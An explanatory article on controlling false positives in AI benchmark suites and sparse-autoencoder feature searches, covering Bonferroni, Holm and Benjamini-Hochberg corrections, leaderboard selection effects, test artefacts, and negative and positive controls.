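# Controlling false positives in automated AI benchmark suites and interpretability feature searches

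## How a large automated screen produces false findings

A screen is an automated procedure that tests many candidates and reports those that pass a threshold, which are called hits. Pharmaceutical laboratories screen chemical compounds, geneticists screen genes, and AI researchers now screen models, test questions and the internal parts of a single model. A hit that lacks the property the researcher was looking for is a false positive. Any large screen is likely to produce some false positives, even when nobody has made a mistake.

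One common screen in AI research is the benchmark suite, which tests many models on many benchmarks. Each benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a scoring rule. *Balance of Benchmarks* (Lin and Lin, 2026) uses a snapshot of the suite maintained by Artificial Analysis, an organisation that ranks AI models. The snapshot contained 5,441 scores for 605 model configurations on 14 benchmarks. Comparing every pair of configurations on a single benchmark would require 182,710 comparisons.

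The other kind of screen, the feature search, looks inside one model. A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token, at each layer of the network, into a long list of numbers called activations. These are hard to interpret because a single number often rises for several unrelated subjects. A common hypothesis is that the model represents more concepts than there are numbers in the list by giving each concept its own direction in the space that the numbers span.

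A sparse autoencoder is a second network, which researchers train to rewrite the activations in a more legible form. Its first half, the encoder, computes a strength for each of many thousands of units and sets negative values to zero. Its second half, the decoder, rebuilds the original list as a weighted sum:

activations ≈ constant + strength₁ × direction₁ + strength₂ × direction₂ + …

Training penalises both the error in the rebuilt list and the total strength of the active units. The second penalty pushes most strengths to zero, so a small fraction of the units has to account for each token. Each unit is called a feature and may correspond to a concept that the model represents. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three sparse autoencoders on Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet, with roughly 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. On average,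 fewer than 300 features were active on any one token. One feature in the largest set responded to both mentions and pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge.

The features have no labels after training. To find those related to sentiment, for example, a researcher collects texts that people have labeled positive or negative and tests every feature against those labels.

### One test, and then 32,000

Suppose a collection of sentences from film reviews is half positive and half negative, and a feature is active on 20 of them, 15 of which are positive. The null hypothesis is that the feature has nothing to do with sentiment. If that were true, each of the 20 sentences would be equally likely to be positive or negative, and a split at least as lopsided as 15 to 5 would occur about 4% of the time. This 4% is the p-value, the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if the null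 hypothesis is true. People often misread it as the probability that the null hypothesis is true.

The researcher fixes a threshold in advance, usually 0.05, and counts any feature with a p-value below it as a hit. Power is the probability that the test detects a real relation. If three quarters of all sentences that activate a feature are positive, the test has a power of about 62% with a sample of 20 sentences and about 90% with a sample of 40.

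A 5% significance threshold works tolerably well for testing one feature. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) describes a researcher who searches an autoencoder's 32,000 features and finds hundreds that correlate with sentiment, most of which may be false. If 100 of the features are truly related to sentiment and the test has 80% power, the screen finds 80 of them. But 5% of the 31,900 unrelated features, or 1,595, also pass, so 4.8% of the 1,675 hits are true.

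The threshold did exactly what it promises. It held the share of unrelated features that pass to 5%. What the researcher wants to know is the share of passing features that are related, the precision of the screen, and that depends on how many related features there were to begin with. If π is the proportion of candidates that truly have the property, the expected precision is approximately

(power × π) / (power × π + threshold × (1 − π)).

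With 32,000 features, a threshold of 0.05 and a power of 80%, it works out as follows.

| Features truly related | True hits | False hits | Share of hits that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1,600 | 0% |
| 10 | 8 | about 1,600 | 0.5% |
| 100 | 80 | 1,595 | 4.8% |
| 1,000 | 800 | 1,550 | 34% |
| 8,000 | 6,400 | 1,200 | 84% |

True hits reach half of the total only when about 1,880 features, or 6% of them, are related to the concept. The researcher does not know which row applies, and the number of hits is a poor guide. Even if the tests were independent, the number of false hits would vary by about 39 (one standard deviation) from one screen to the next, so a total of 1,675 is not far outside what a screen with no true features could produce. The number varies more when features fire together.

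At a stricter threshold of 0.001, only about 32 unrelated features pass, but the test also misses more of the related ones. Correction procedures balance these two kinds of error by setting the threshold based on the number of tests.

Which candidates enter the screen also matters. Enkhbayar ran a real search on Pythia-70M, a small open language model, using an autoencoder with 32,768 features and 4,096 sentences from film reviews, but tested only the 512 most active features. A procedure designed to keep false positives to 10% of the hits selected 129 features. Enkhbayar concluded that about a quarter of the features tested carried real information about sentiment and that the rest were noise or spurious correlation. The claim about the rest is too strong, because a feature can carry real information and still miss the threshold if the test lacks power. If a quarter is roughly right, though,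 this pool resembles the bottom row of the table much more than the middle one. The estimate covers only the 512 most active features and cannot be extended to the other 32,256.

### Chance across many tests

The best-known demonstration of false findings from chance alone comes from brain imaging. Bennett, Baird and colleagues (2009), in *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon*, scanned a dead salmon while showing it photographs of people in social situations and asking it to identify each person's emotion. The photographs alternated with 12-second rests, and the scanner recorded 140 images of the fish.

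Functional magnetic resonance imaging divides the scanned volume into small blocks called voxels and tracks a signal related to blood oxygen in each. The team tested whether each voxel's signal differed between photographs and rest, using a significance threshold of 0.001, far stricter than 0.05, and ignoring any group smaller than three voxels. Of 8,064 voxels, 16 passed, several of them in a cluster of 81 cubic millimetres inside the brain cavity. Chance alone would produce about eight on average. The excess is less surprising because standard processing blurs each image, which makes the signals in neighbouring voxels rise and fall together, so false positives tend to cluster.

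Bennett and colleagues later published the study as a full article. The original poster reports 15 photographs and the article reports 48, but both describe the same test and outcome. When the team corrected for the number of voxels, no significant voxels remained, even with the permitted error rate relaxed from 5% to 25%. The team was criticizing ordinary practice. Of 260 studies of this type that the journal *NeuroImage* published in 2008, 67 reported results without any such correction. Many researchers relied instead on a strict threshold and a minimum cluster size, but the salmon results had passed both.

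False findings also accumulate when comparing AI models, even with far fewer tests. Comparing four models in pairs takes six tests. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) estimates that if the models are equally good and the tests are independent, a threshold of 0.05 gives about a 26% chance of at least one false claim. The chance was 19% in a simulation where the models answered the same questions, so the tests were not independent. In real data from six models with close scores on 1,497 questions from the benchmark MMLU-Pro, 5 of the 15 pairs differed significantly before correction and 3 after it.

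Chance also inflates the size of the winning result. Bennett and colleagues warned of a related error, in which a researcher picks out the voxels with the highest correlation and then reports that same correlation, which luck helped to raise. Leaderboards have this problem by design, because they select the top model by its score and then report that score. In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) measured the effect for 173 models on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 software engineering tasks. Two models tied for first place at 79.2%. The team repeatedly resampled the tasks and reranked the models, and estimated that luck accounted for about 0.9 percentage points of that score and that 13 models belonged in a leading group whose order could not be determined from the data.

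The record on this benchmark rose 13 times during 2025, and 7 of the rises were smaller than 0.9 points. Those seven gains could still be real, because luck had also inflated each previous record, and some of the inflation cancels when one record is subtracted from the next. But a half-point gain on 500 tasks is weak evidence that the new model is better.

A larger sample reduces only one of these errors. The inflation that Xu and colleagues describe falls with the square root of the number of tasks, so four times as many tasks would halve it. The number of false hits stays the same, because a threshold of 0.05 lets through 5% of the unrelated candidates whatever the sample size. Correcting for the number of tests addresses the false hits. A second measurement on fresh data helps with both errors, because luck in the first sample does not carry over to the second. Of the 1,595 false hits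 in the example above, only about 80 would pass a second test at 0.05.

### Artefacts that more data does not remove

An artefact is a regularity in the test material that correlates with the property of interest. For example, a feature might be active whenever the correct answer to a multiple-choice question is labelled A. If the model also tends to get those questions wrong, the feature will predict errors, even when the researcher adds more questions of the same kind. Because the correlation is real, a larger sample only lowers its p-value, and a correction for multiple tests does not filter it out.

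Nourbakhsh, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence*, looked for such artefacts in two small models from Google's Gemma 3 family. They used nearly 1.5 million prompts built from eight multiple-choice datasets. Their adaptation of HalluSAE, a published method that searches for features that predict wrong answers, returned 711 features. They then scored each feature for four kinds of contamination: whether its activity followed the letter of the correct answer, whether it followed the wording of the prompt template, whether it shifted when the answers were reordered, and whether it tracked properties of the text such as length or subject. Of the 711 features, 679 (95.5%) exceeded the team's limit on at least one score in every setting where the method had chosen them.

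A feature fails if it ranks in the top fifth of the tested features on any of the four scores. If the scores were independent, 59% of features would fail in any given setting, even if all of them were clean. The 95.5% failure rate is therefore high, but it doesn't show that 95.5% of the features are purely artefacts. The same experiment's comparison with randomly drawn features is at least as informative. On a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect, the HalluSAE features scored 0.775 at predicting errors on new questions, and the random features scored 0.761.

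The remedy is to vary the suspected cause and hold everything else fixed. Nourbakhsh and colleagues presented each question in three templates and with its answers in several orders, which separates features that follow an answer's letter from those that follow its content. This method catches only the artefacts somebody thought to look for. Of the 55 features that passed the team's filters and went on to the main experiment, 26 still had a tag for an artefact or a particular subject matter.

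*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that false findings in interpretability are a deeper problem than the one in the salmon study. Correcting for multiple comparisons removed the salmon's apparent brain activity, but some interpretability methods return plausible explanations even for networks with random weights. The paper argues that this happens because several incompatible explanations often fit the same data equally well. For example, "this feature tracks errors" and "this feature tracks the letter A" both fit the data until someone moves the letters.

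### A sound measurement with the wrong claim attached

A genuine hit can still lead to a false conclusion if the researcher measures one thing and claims another. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, illustrates this with sentiment. A feature may predict a text's sentiment, let a researcher steer the model towards cheerful or gloomy output, or be used by the model itself to determine sentiment. Evidence for one of these does not establish the others.

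Nourbakhsh and colleagues tested whether features that predict errors also cause them. After filtering their own set of error-predicting features, they altered one feature at a time while the model processed the question and the answer options, and checked whether a wrong answer became right. This corrected 0.189% of the initially wrong answers, compared with 0.058% when they altered randomly chosen active features. The difference is statistically clear, so the selected features have some influence on the answer, but altering them rarely corrected an error. The results therefore justify describing these features as predictors of errors, but not as causes.

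The gap matters most when a feature's label is alarming. Templeton and colleagues found features in Claude 3 Sonnet that respond to deception and power-seeking, but cautioned against reading much into their existence, since a model can know about lies without telling any. A perfectly clean test could establish that a feature is active on text about lying, but a larger sample or a stricter threshold would not make that result evidence that the model lies. A researcher would need to either run an experiment in which the model has an opportunity to deceive someone or make a more modest claim.

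## Error rates and the set of tests they cover

A threshold of 0.05 limits how often a single test of an unrelated candidate produces a hit, but as the search through 32,000 features showed, it guarantees little about the list of hits. Statisticians have therefore defined error rates for whole sets of tests, along with procedures that keep each rate below a chosen level. With all of these procedures, the researcher still has to decide which tests count as one set.

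### What each rate measures

The per-test error rate is the probability that a test produces a hit when its null hypothesis is true. The significance threshold sets this rate.

The family-wise error rate is the probability of at least one false positive in a stated set of tests, which statisticians call a family. For ten independent tests, each run at the 0.05 significance level and all with true null hypotheses, this rate is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%.

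The false discovery rate is the expected share of false positives among the hits, meaning the average over imagined repetitions of the whole screen. The share counts as zero when there are no hits. Precision describes the one list that the researcher has. Enkhbayar's search for sentiment features used knockoffs, a method that compares each feature with an artificial copy, and returned 129 features at a false discovery rate of 10%. If the method's assumptions hold, a list of that length would contain about 13 false features on average, but this particular list could contain 3 or 30.

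When no candidate has the property, as with the dead salmon, every hit is false and the false discovery rate equals the family-wise error rate. The two rates diverge as the number of real effects grows. A screen that typically returns 800 true hits and 40 false ones has a false discovery rate of about 5%, but its family-wise error rate is practically 100%. A 5% false discovery rate is acceptable if a second experiment will weed out the 40 false hits, but it is a poor standard for a press release that names one model as better than another.

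### Three procedures on ten p-values

Suppose a developer compares a new model with its predecessor on ten benchmarks and sorts the resulting p-values from smallest to largest. Six are below 0.05. The table shows the limit for each p-value under three common corrections, each applied at the 0.05 level.

| Rank | p-value | Bonferroni limit | Holm limit | Benjamini-Hochberg limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
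| 1 | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.0050 | 0.005 |
| 2 | 0.008 | 0.005 | 0.0056 | 0.010 |
| 3 | 0.012 | 0.005 | 0.0063 | 0.015 |
| 4 | 0.018 | 0.005 | 0.0071 | 0.020 |
| 5 | 0.030 | 0.005 | 0.0083 | 0.025 |
| 6 | 0.041 | 0.005 | 0.0100 | 0.030 |
| 7 | 0.20 | 0.005 | 0.0125 | 0.035 |
| 8 | 0.35 | 0.005 | 0.0167 | 0.040 |
| 9 | 0.60 | 0.005 | 0.0250 | 0.045 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.005 | 0.0500 | 0.050 |

The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests and applies the result, 0.005, to each test. Only the smallest p-value passes. The correction keeps the family-wise error rate at or below 5% because the probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their separate probabilities, and ten times 0.005 is 0.05.

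Sture Holm's 1979 procedure gives the same guarantee as Bonferroni's and is never stricter. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/10, the next with 0.05/9, then 0.05/8, and stops at the first p-value that exceeds its limit. Here 0.001 passes, but 0.008 exceeds 0.05/9 (about 0.0056), so the procedure ends with one hit. To see why the looser limits are safe, suppose that seven of the ten null hypotheses are true. When the procedure first reaches one of those seven, it has passed at most three others, so it is still dividing by at least seven. A false positive therefore requires at least one of the seven p-values to fall below 0.05/7, which has a probability of at most 5% by Bonferroni's argument.

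The difference between Holm and Bonferroni is small but can decide a close case. When Mandujano Reyes compared six models in 15 pairs, one pair had a p-value of 0.0034 in one version of the analysis, just over the Bonferroni limit of 0.0033. Two other pairs had already passed, so the Holm limit would have been 0.05/13, or 0.0038, and this pair would have passed too.

Benjamini and Hochberg's 1995 procedure controls the false discovery rate instead. It ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and sets each one's limit at 0.05 times its rank, divided by the number of tests. It then finds the largest p-value that is within its limit and counts that result and all those ranked before it as hits. The fourth p-value, 0.018, is within its limit of 0.020, but the fifth and sixth exceed theirs, so there are four hits. The second would still count if it were 0.011, above its limit of 0.010, because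 the fourth is within its limit.

These limits come from estimating how many hits are false. If all ten null hypotheses were true, a threshold of 0.018 would let through 10 × 0.018 = 0.18 false hits on average. There were four hits, so the estimated false share is 0.18/4, or 4.5%. Including the fifth p-value would raise the estimate to 6%.

### Tests that rise and fall together

Tests in a family are seldom independent. Features fire on the same sentences, and models answer the same questions.

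Bonferroni and Holm control the family-wise error rate under any form of dependence, because the probability that at least one event occurs never exceeds the sum of the events' probabilities. Dependence affects how much power they lose. If ten tests at the 5% level were copies of one another, the uncorrected family-wise error rate would be 5%, and Bonferroni would lower it to 0.5%, needlessly reducing power.

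Comparisons between models are partly correlated because pairs share models. With four models, one model's lucky run affects three of the six comparisons, which is why the simulation by Mandujano Reyes gave a 19% chance of a false claim rather than the 26% expected if the comparisons were independent. Bonferroni brought the rate down to 4.2%, so in this case it was only slightly stricter than necessary. Mandujano Reyes also tried a single test of whether any of the four models differ, which had an error rate of 5.2%, and recommends running such a test before comparing pairs.

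The proof of the Benjamini-Hochberg guarantee covers only independent tests and certain kinds of positive dependence, in which a low p-value on one test makes low p-values on the others more likely. Pairwise comparisons do not clearly qualify, because a lucky run by model B shrinks A's lead over B while increasing B's lead over C. Benjamini and Daniel Yekutieli proved in 2001 that dividing every limit by 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/m, where m is the number of tests, restores the guarantee under any dependence. The divisor is 2.9 for ten tests, which leaves one hit in the table above, and about 11 for 32,000 tests. Even where the guarantee holds, dependence makes individual lists less reliable, since features that fire together tend to be false hits together. Most lists may then contain very few false hits and an occasional list a great many, while the average share of false hits remains 5%.

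Some procedures exploit relationships among the tests. Juliet Shaffer's version of Holm's procedure uses the logical constraints among null hypotheses for pairs of models. With three models, if A and B differ, C cannot equal both, so at most one of the two remaining null hypotheses can be true. After the first rejection, the divisor therefore drops from 3 to 1, rather than to 2 as in Holm's original. The Romano-Wolf procedure estimates how strongly the comparisons are correlated by resampling the test questions many times, keeping each question's scores for all models together.

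*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) compares eleven ways of handling multiple comparisons, including no correction, in simulations with 3 to 20 models or prompts scored on the same items. On pass/fail scores, Bonferroni and Holm had family-wise error rates of 2.3% against a target of 5%, and Romano-Wolf had 3.5%. The Friedman-Nemenyi test, long a standard choice in machine learning, almost never produced a false positive, but it separated the best candidate from all the others in only 8% of the simulations where a best one existed. That rate was 22% for Holm, 23% for Shaffer and Romano-Wolf, and 26% for Benjamini-Hochberg, which allows more false positives when some of the differences are real.

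Arawjo recommends Romano-Wolf for 30 or more items, and Shaffer for fewer items or when passes or failures are very rare. With only 10 items of real benchmark data, Romano-Wolf's error rate rose to 7.8%. But choosing which tests to include in the family can matter far more than choosing among the sensible family-wise methods, which differ by only a point or two of power. A researcher who uses Holm throughout therefore loses little power.

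### Which tests form the family

Putting more tests in a family makes each claim harder to establish. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, expresses the cost as a number of questions. To detect a given gap between two models, a benchmark needs

questions = ((z_threshold + z_power) × σ / gap)².

Here z_threshold is the number of standard errors a result must reach to count as significant, which is 1.96 at a threshold of 0.05. z_power is 0.84 for a power of 80%, and σ is the standard deviation, across questions, of the difference between the two models' scores. For models with accuracies of 65% and 60% and a correlation of 0.30 between their scores, the formula gives 1,028 questions. If the comparison is one of 40, the Bonferroni correction raises z_threshold to 3.23 and the number of questions to about 2,170, which is 2.11 times as many.

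The number of questions needed grows slowly after that. Under the formula, comparing all 182,710 pairs in the Artificial Analysis snapshot requires about 4.6 times as many questions as a single comparison. If all the models were equally good, an uncorrected threshold of 0.05 would yield more than 9,000 false claims.

Kotawala applied the formula to five small open models on four tasks, for a total of 40 pairs. For 11 pairs, the benchmark had too few questions to detect a gap of the observed size with 80% power. Bonferroni correction raised that number to 14. This power requirement is stricter than ordinary significance, and failing it does not imply that the two models are equal. Before correction, all seven gaps of up to two percentage points failed, and every gap above five points passed. After correction, one gap above five points also failed.

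Even a single table has more than one defensible family of tests. Kotawala distinguishes claims about neighbouring ranks from claims about all pairs, and requires researchers to choose between them before looking at the p-values. A top ten contains 9 neighbouring pairs and 45 pairs in total. MMLU-Pro has 12,032 questions, which is too few for 4 of the 9 neighbouring comparisons among its top ten models. Correcting for 9 tests leaves that number unchanged, but correcting for 45 raises it to 5, because the comparison between fifth and sixth place then needs about 12,380 questions instead of 5,786.

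With Benjamini-Hochberg, adding tests to the family can increase or decrease the number of hits among the original tests, even though the evidence for those tests hasn't changed. The ten p-values above gave four hits. If we add ten benchmarks that show no effect, with p-values all above 0.5, only one of those hits survives. If we instead add ten benchmarks with p-values below 0.0001, five of the original ten pass.

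This is a problem for large leaderboards. When a board mixes recent models with old or tiny ones, most pairs are clear wins, and their tiny p-values raise the p-value limit for all the others. If 90% of all pairs are clear wins, the limit for a close pair is at least 0.045, close to the uncorrected 0.05. The false discovery rate over the whole board stays below 5%, but a reader who looks only at the top few places sees mainly close pairs, where the share of false discoveries can be much higher. A family limited to comparisons among the leading models would suit that reader better.

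The family should contain every test whose result could have produced the claim. If a developer announces in advance a single comparison between a new model and its predecessor, that comparison needs no correction, even if the same paper contains fifty other tests. If the developer instead scans all the tables and puts the most impressive gain in the abstract, the family covers all the tables. Two teams with identical data on the same pair of models may then reach different verdicts because the second team also tested other pairs. This is a common objection, since both teams have the same evidence about that pair. Readers should still expect more luck in the second team's result, because that team chose the comparison for how it came out, while the first would have reported it regardless.

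This principle is hard to apply to leaderboards because they keep growing, and each new model adds a comparison with every model already listed. If the family includes every model ever submitted, a claim that one model beats another can pass in January and fail in June without any new data on either model. One solution is to set the thresholds in advance, for example by testing the nth claim at 0.05/(n × (n + 1)). These thresholds never add up to more than 0.05, however many claims are tested, so earlier results never need revision. But the first claim gets a threshold of 0.025 and the hundredth gets about 0.000005, so later claims need stronger evidence only because they were tested later.

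Continuous updating also raises the false positive rate when somebody can stop collecting data once the result looks good. Kotawala tested a stricter threshold that remains valid however often anyone checks the results. At the size of MMLU-Pro, it required 2.15 times as many questions and left 5 of the 9 neighbouring pairs of models unresolved instead of 4. This threshold protects against repeated checks of the same pair, but a leaderboard that keeps adding models would still need a correction for the number of pairs.

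Few benchmark papers choose a family of tests. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Study identifies weaknesses in how AI systems are evaluated* (2025) reports that a team of 42 researchers reviewed 445 AI benchmarks and found that only 16% of the studies used statistical methods when comparing models. Correcting for multiple tests is a statistical method, so at most 16% of the studies did it.

### The best of many unreported tests

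Every correction described so far requires knowing how many tests were run. A developer who tries 20 variants of a model and publishes only the best score has run 20 tests, but outsiders see only one.

If the 20 variants are equally good and their scores differ only through random, normally distributed errors, the published score, which is the highest of the 20, will on average be 1.9 standard errors above the true level. The average excess is 0.6 standard errors for two variants, 1.5 for ten and 2.2 for fifty. If each of the 20 variants is tested against an equally good rival, with a 2.5% chance of a falsely significant win, the chance of at least one such win is about 40% when the tests are independent and somewhat less when they share the rival's errors.

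*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined this practice on Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard where visitors enter a prompt, receive answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. A statistical model converts the votes into scores, and a 100-point lead corresponds to winning about 64% of decisive votes. Providers could test unreleased variants of their models on the site without publishing the results. The researchers sampled comparisons from January to March 2025 and identified 27 private variants from Meta before it released Llama 4, and 10 from Google. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard.

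The team also measured the noise directly by submitting two identical copies of one Cohere model. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Their 95% intervals extend about 21 points either way, so each score has a standard error of about 11 points, and a 17-point gap between identical models is not unusual. Two different variants of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about 3% of the time.

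LMArena, which operates the leaderboard, disputed the conclusions. *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* correctly points out that the intervals of the identical copies overlap. But this overlap does not answer the concern about private testing, because a developer who can publish the higher of two noisy scores benefits from the noise.

The two sides disagree most about the size of the gain. Singh and colleagues simulated it, and their paper gives two figures that are hard to reconcile, about 100 points from 10 variants and about 50 points from 20. LMArena replied that the simulation used an arbitrary spread, and put the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes. The same formula produces all these figures from different spreads. A gain of 100 points from 10 variants implies a standard deviation of 65 points between scores, while LMArena's figure implies about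 5. The experiment with identical copies suggests 11. With that spread, the best of 27 equally good variants would score about 22 points too high. Luck could therefore move a model several places, but a gain of 100 points would require variants that differ in how much voters like them.

LMArena regards that second kind of gain as a benefit, since the site helps developers find their best model. This is right as far as error rates go, because a variant that voters truly prefer keeps its lead when new people vote, so there is no false positive to correct. The dispute over private testing is about fairness, and no statistical correction will resolve it. Singh and colleagues object that only some providers seemed to know about private testing, and that a stronger family of models limited to one submission can rank below a weaker family with many. LMArena says that its policy has been public since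 March 2024 and is open to every provider.

The two sides proposed different remedies for the part of the gain that is due to luck. Singh and colleagues want every score published, including those of private variants, and a public limit on the number of variants, for example three at a time. Outsiders would then know the size of the family. If a developer had tested more than 10 models in parallel, LMArena planned to mark the released model's score as provisional until it had received 2,000 new votes after release. If the score pools old and new votes, this reduces the inflation but does not remove it. A model that gained 11 points by luck in its first 3,000 votes would still have about 6.6 of those points after 2,000 more. Scoring the released model on new votes alone would remove the inflation entirely.

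### When the p-values are wrong

Bonferroni, Holm and Benjamini-Hochberg all assume that the p-values are valid, and they cannot detect or correct invalid ones. A p-value is valid if, when the null hypothesis is true, it falls below 0.05 at most 5% of the time, below 0.005 at most 0.5% of the time, and so on for every threshold.

One common cause of failure is treating related questions as independent. A model tends to get questions about the same passage right or wrong together, so they provide less information than the same number of independent questions. In simulations by Mandujano Reyes, the correct standard error of a model's score was 1.4 to 2.1 times the one that ignored clusters of related questions. If the standard error of a comparison is too small by a factor of 1.4, a test at 0.05 gives a false positive 16% of the time instead of 5%. The relative error is larger at stricter thresholds.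 At the Bonferroni limit of 0.005, the true rate is about 4.5%, nine times the intended rate.

On MMLU-Pro, treating the 14 subjects as clusters mattered more than correcting for the number of tests. Clustering raised the number of unresolved pairs of neighbouring models from 4 to 6, whereas correcting for 9 tests changes none of Kotawala's verdicts on these pairs and correcting for 45 changes one. The models in fourth and fifth place differed by 6.6 percentage points, and 432 questions seemed enough to establish the gap. With clustering, the estimate rose to 13,621 questions, more than the 12,032 in the benchmark, because the gap came mostly from particular subjects. Clustering is appropriate if the 14 subjects stand for a wider range of subjects, but not if the claim is only about performance on those 14.

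Bias in the scoring is harder to fix because more data makes a false positive more likely. Suppose two models are equally good, but the language model that grades them favors longer answers and adds 2 percentage points to the wordier model's score. If the difference in score has a standard deviation of 0.5 per question, the false gap is 0.8 standard errors on 400 questions, which is not statistically significant. On 10,000 questions it is 4 standard errors, with a p-value of about 0.00006, and it would still be significant after a Bonferroni correction for more than 700 tests.

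A biased grader can pass the usual check of agreement with human graders and still produce false positives. Arawjo simulated biased graders using a five-point scale and found that, for most measures of agreement, false positives were most common when agreement with humans was between 0.80 and 0.90, which is conventionally called almost perfect. This is probably because a small, consistent preference barely lowers agreement, while the lack of other noise makes the preference easier to detect as a difference between models. Correcting for multiple tests does not remove these false positives.

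## What negative and positive controls measure

A researcher can detect invalid p-values and biased scoring by running the procedure on controls, which are cases whose right answer is already known.

A negative control is a case known to lack the property being searched for. It goes through the same procedure as the real candidates, and the share of negative controls that come out as hits estimates the procedure's false positive rate. A positive control is a case known to have the property, and the share of positive controls that come out as hits estimates the procedure's power. In a search for sentiment features, a negative control could be an artificial feature that fires on randomly chosen film reviews, and a positive control could be one that fires mostly on favorable reviews.

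Negative and positive controls can't replace each other, because a procedure that never reports anything passes every negative control and one that reports everything passes every positive control. If a search finds no feature for deception, the result is reassuring only if the same search would have found such a feature had it existed.

Power also depends on how strong the property is. The test that examines 20 sentences on which a feature is active detects a positive control 99% of the time if 90% of the sentences that activate the control are positive. Its power falls to 62% if 75% of them are positive, and to 13% if 60% are. A researcher who builds only strong positive controls will therefore overestimate the chance of finding weak features.

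### Baselines, placebos and held-out data

A baseline is the result of a simpler method, and it shows how much a new method adds. In the study by Nourbakhsh and colleagues, randomly drawn features served as a baseline, and they predicted errors almost as well as the selected features. They were not negative controls, because nobody knew they were unrelated to errors, and some probably were related.

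A placebo is an imitation treatment that lets a drug trial separate the drug's effect from the effects of expectation and attention. Patients who take a placebo may really improve, so their improvement is not a false positive. A negative control for the whole trial would compare two placebo groups and check whether the analysis shows a difference. Singh and colleagues submitted identical copies of one model to Chatbot Arena, which served as the same kind of control for a leaderboard.

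A held-out test set is data that the researcher sets aside while choosing among candidates. Testing on it corrects for candidates that were chosen because they scored well by luck, but a feature that follows the letter A will still predict errors on held-out questions from the same source. Since nobody knows in advance whether that feature is a true hit, its held-out score cannot show that it is a false positive.

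### When a convincing result is evidence

Kamitani and Shirakawa (2026), in *Phantom Evidence*, combine the two rates into a measure of how much a result should change anyone's mind. By Bayes's theorem,

odds after the result = odds before the result × (probability of a convincing result if the claim is true / probability of a convincing result if the claim is false).

The likelihood ratio is the test's power, which positive controls estimate, divided by its false positive rate, which negative controls estimate. In a search for 100 sentiment features among 32,000, with a power of 80% and a false positive rate of 5%, the ratio is 16. A hit therefore raises the odds that a feature is related to sentiment from 1:319 to 16:319. This is a precision of 4.8%, the same as counting true and false hits gives.

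A result with a likelihood ratio of 1 is not evidence, however impressive it looks. Kamitani and Shirakawa argue that generative AI pushes the ratio towards 1, because developers train models to produce output that people find plausible, and such output is easy to make whether or not it is true.

The main example is research that tries to reconstruct the picture a person is looking at from recordings of brain activity. Recent methods feed the recording into an image generator, which can produce a photorealistic picture even when the recording contributes almost nothing. To illustrate how much the choice of test can matter for the same reconstruction, suppose that judges find 95% of genuine reconstructions realistic and 90% of spurious ones. Genuine reconstructions are then only about 1.06 times as likely to pass as spurious ones, so realism is nearly worthless as evidence. Now suppose that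 the test is to identify the picture the person saw among 100 candidates, and that genuine reconstructions pass 90% of the time and spurious ones 1% of the time, the rate expected from guessing. Genuine reconstructions are then 90 times as likely to pass.

The 1% pass rate for spurious reconstructions is an assumption until somebody measures it. If a spurious reconstruction conveys only that the picture showed an animal, and 10 of the 100 candidates are animals, it will pass 10% of the time and the ratio will be 9. A team can also make the test circular by scoring reconstructions on the same image features it used to build them. Kamitani and Shirakawa describe a case in which such a test, choosing between the right picture and one alternative, picked the right one about 75% of the time, against 50% for guessing. The reconstructions looked substantially different from the originals, and a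 separate pixel comparison gave a result near chance.

A negative control also has to go through every step applied to the real candidates, including the selection of the best result. If one analysis of a false claim looks convincing 1% of the time, at least one of 20 independent analyses will look convincing 18% of the time, just as the family-wise error rate grows with the number of tests. At that rate, the likelihood ratio in the 100-candidate example falls from 90 to at most 5.5, because the numerator cannot exceed 1. With 69 analyses, a false claim has about a 50% chance of producing at least one convincing result. A negative control that runs only one analysis would still give a rate of 1%, so to measure the 18% rate, the researcher has to run all 20 analyses on each control and keep the best result.

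Kamitani and Shirakawa admit several limits. Their mathematics is ordinary Bayesian inference. A clean negative control is sometimes impossible to build, because the signs that convince the judges are effects of the property itself, and removing the property removes them too. The denominator, which is the pass rate when the claim is false, also depends on how the claim is false. A reconstruction that conveys only the category and one that benefits from leaked answers will pass at different rates, so researchers should state which alternative they measured. There is no single correct count of the analyses a team could have tried. The main example comes from Kamitani and Shirakawa's own earlier work, and they chose it from several candidates.

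In emphasizing the denominator, they assume that true claims nearly always look convincing. They concede that this assumption fails in fields with low power, and that a harder test tends to lower both the numerator and the denominator. In a feature search, the power for weak features may be far below 100%, so a researcher needs positive controls to measure the numerator.

### How many controls are needed

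If the true false positive rate is f, the probability that n independent negative controls produce no false positives is (1 − f)ⁿ. When none occur, the 95% upper bound on f is the value at which this probability falls to 5%, or roughly 3/n. The bound is therefore about 5% with 60 controls and about 1% with 300. A single false positive among 60 controls raises it to 7.7%. The same calculation works for positive controls, so if a procedure detects all 60 of 60, the 95% lower bound on its power is about 95%.

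These bounds are loose for a large screen. In a search of 32,000 features of which 100 are related to sentiment, a false positive rate of 1% would produce 319 false hits alongside 80 true ones at 80% power. A procedure that produced no false positives on 300 negative controls could therefore return a list that is 80% false. Confirming a rate of 0.1% takes about 3,000 clean controls, and confirming a rate as low as the Bonferroni threshold for 32,000 tests would take about 1.9 million. A few dozen controls are enough to reveal a badly inflated error rate.

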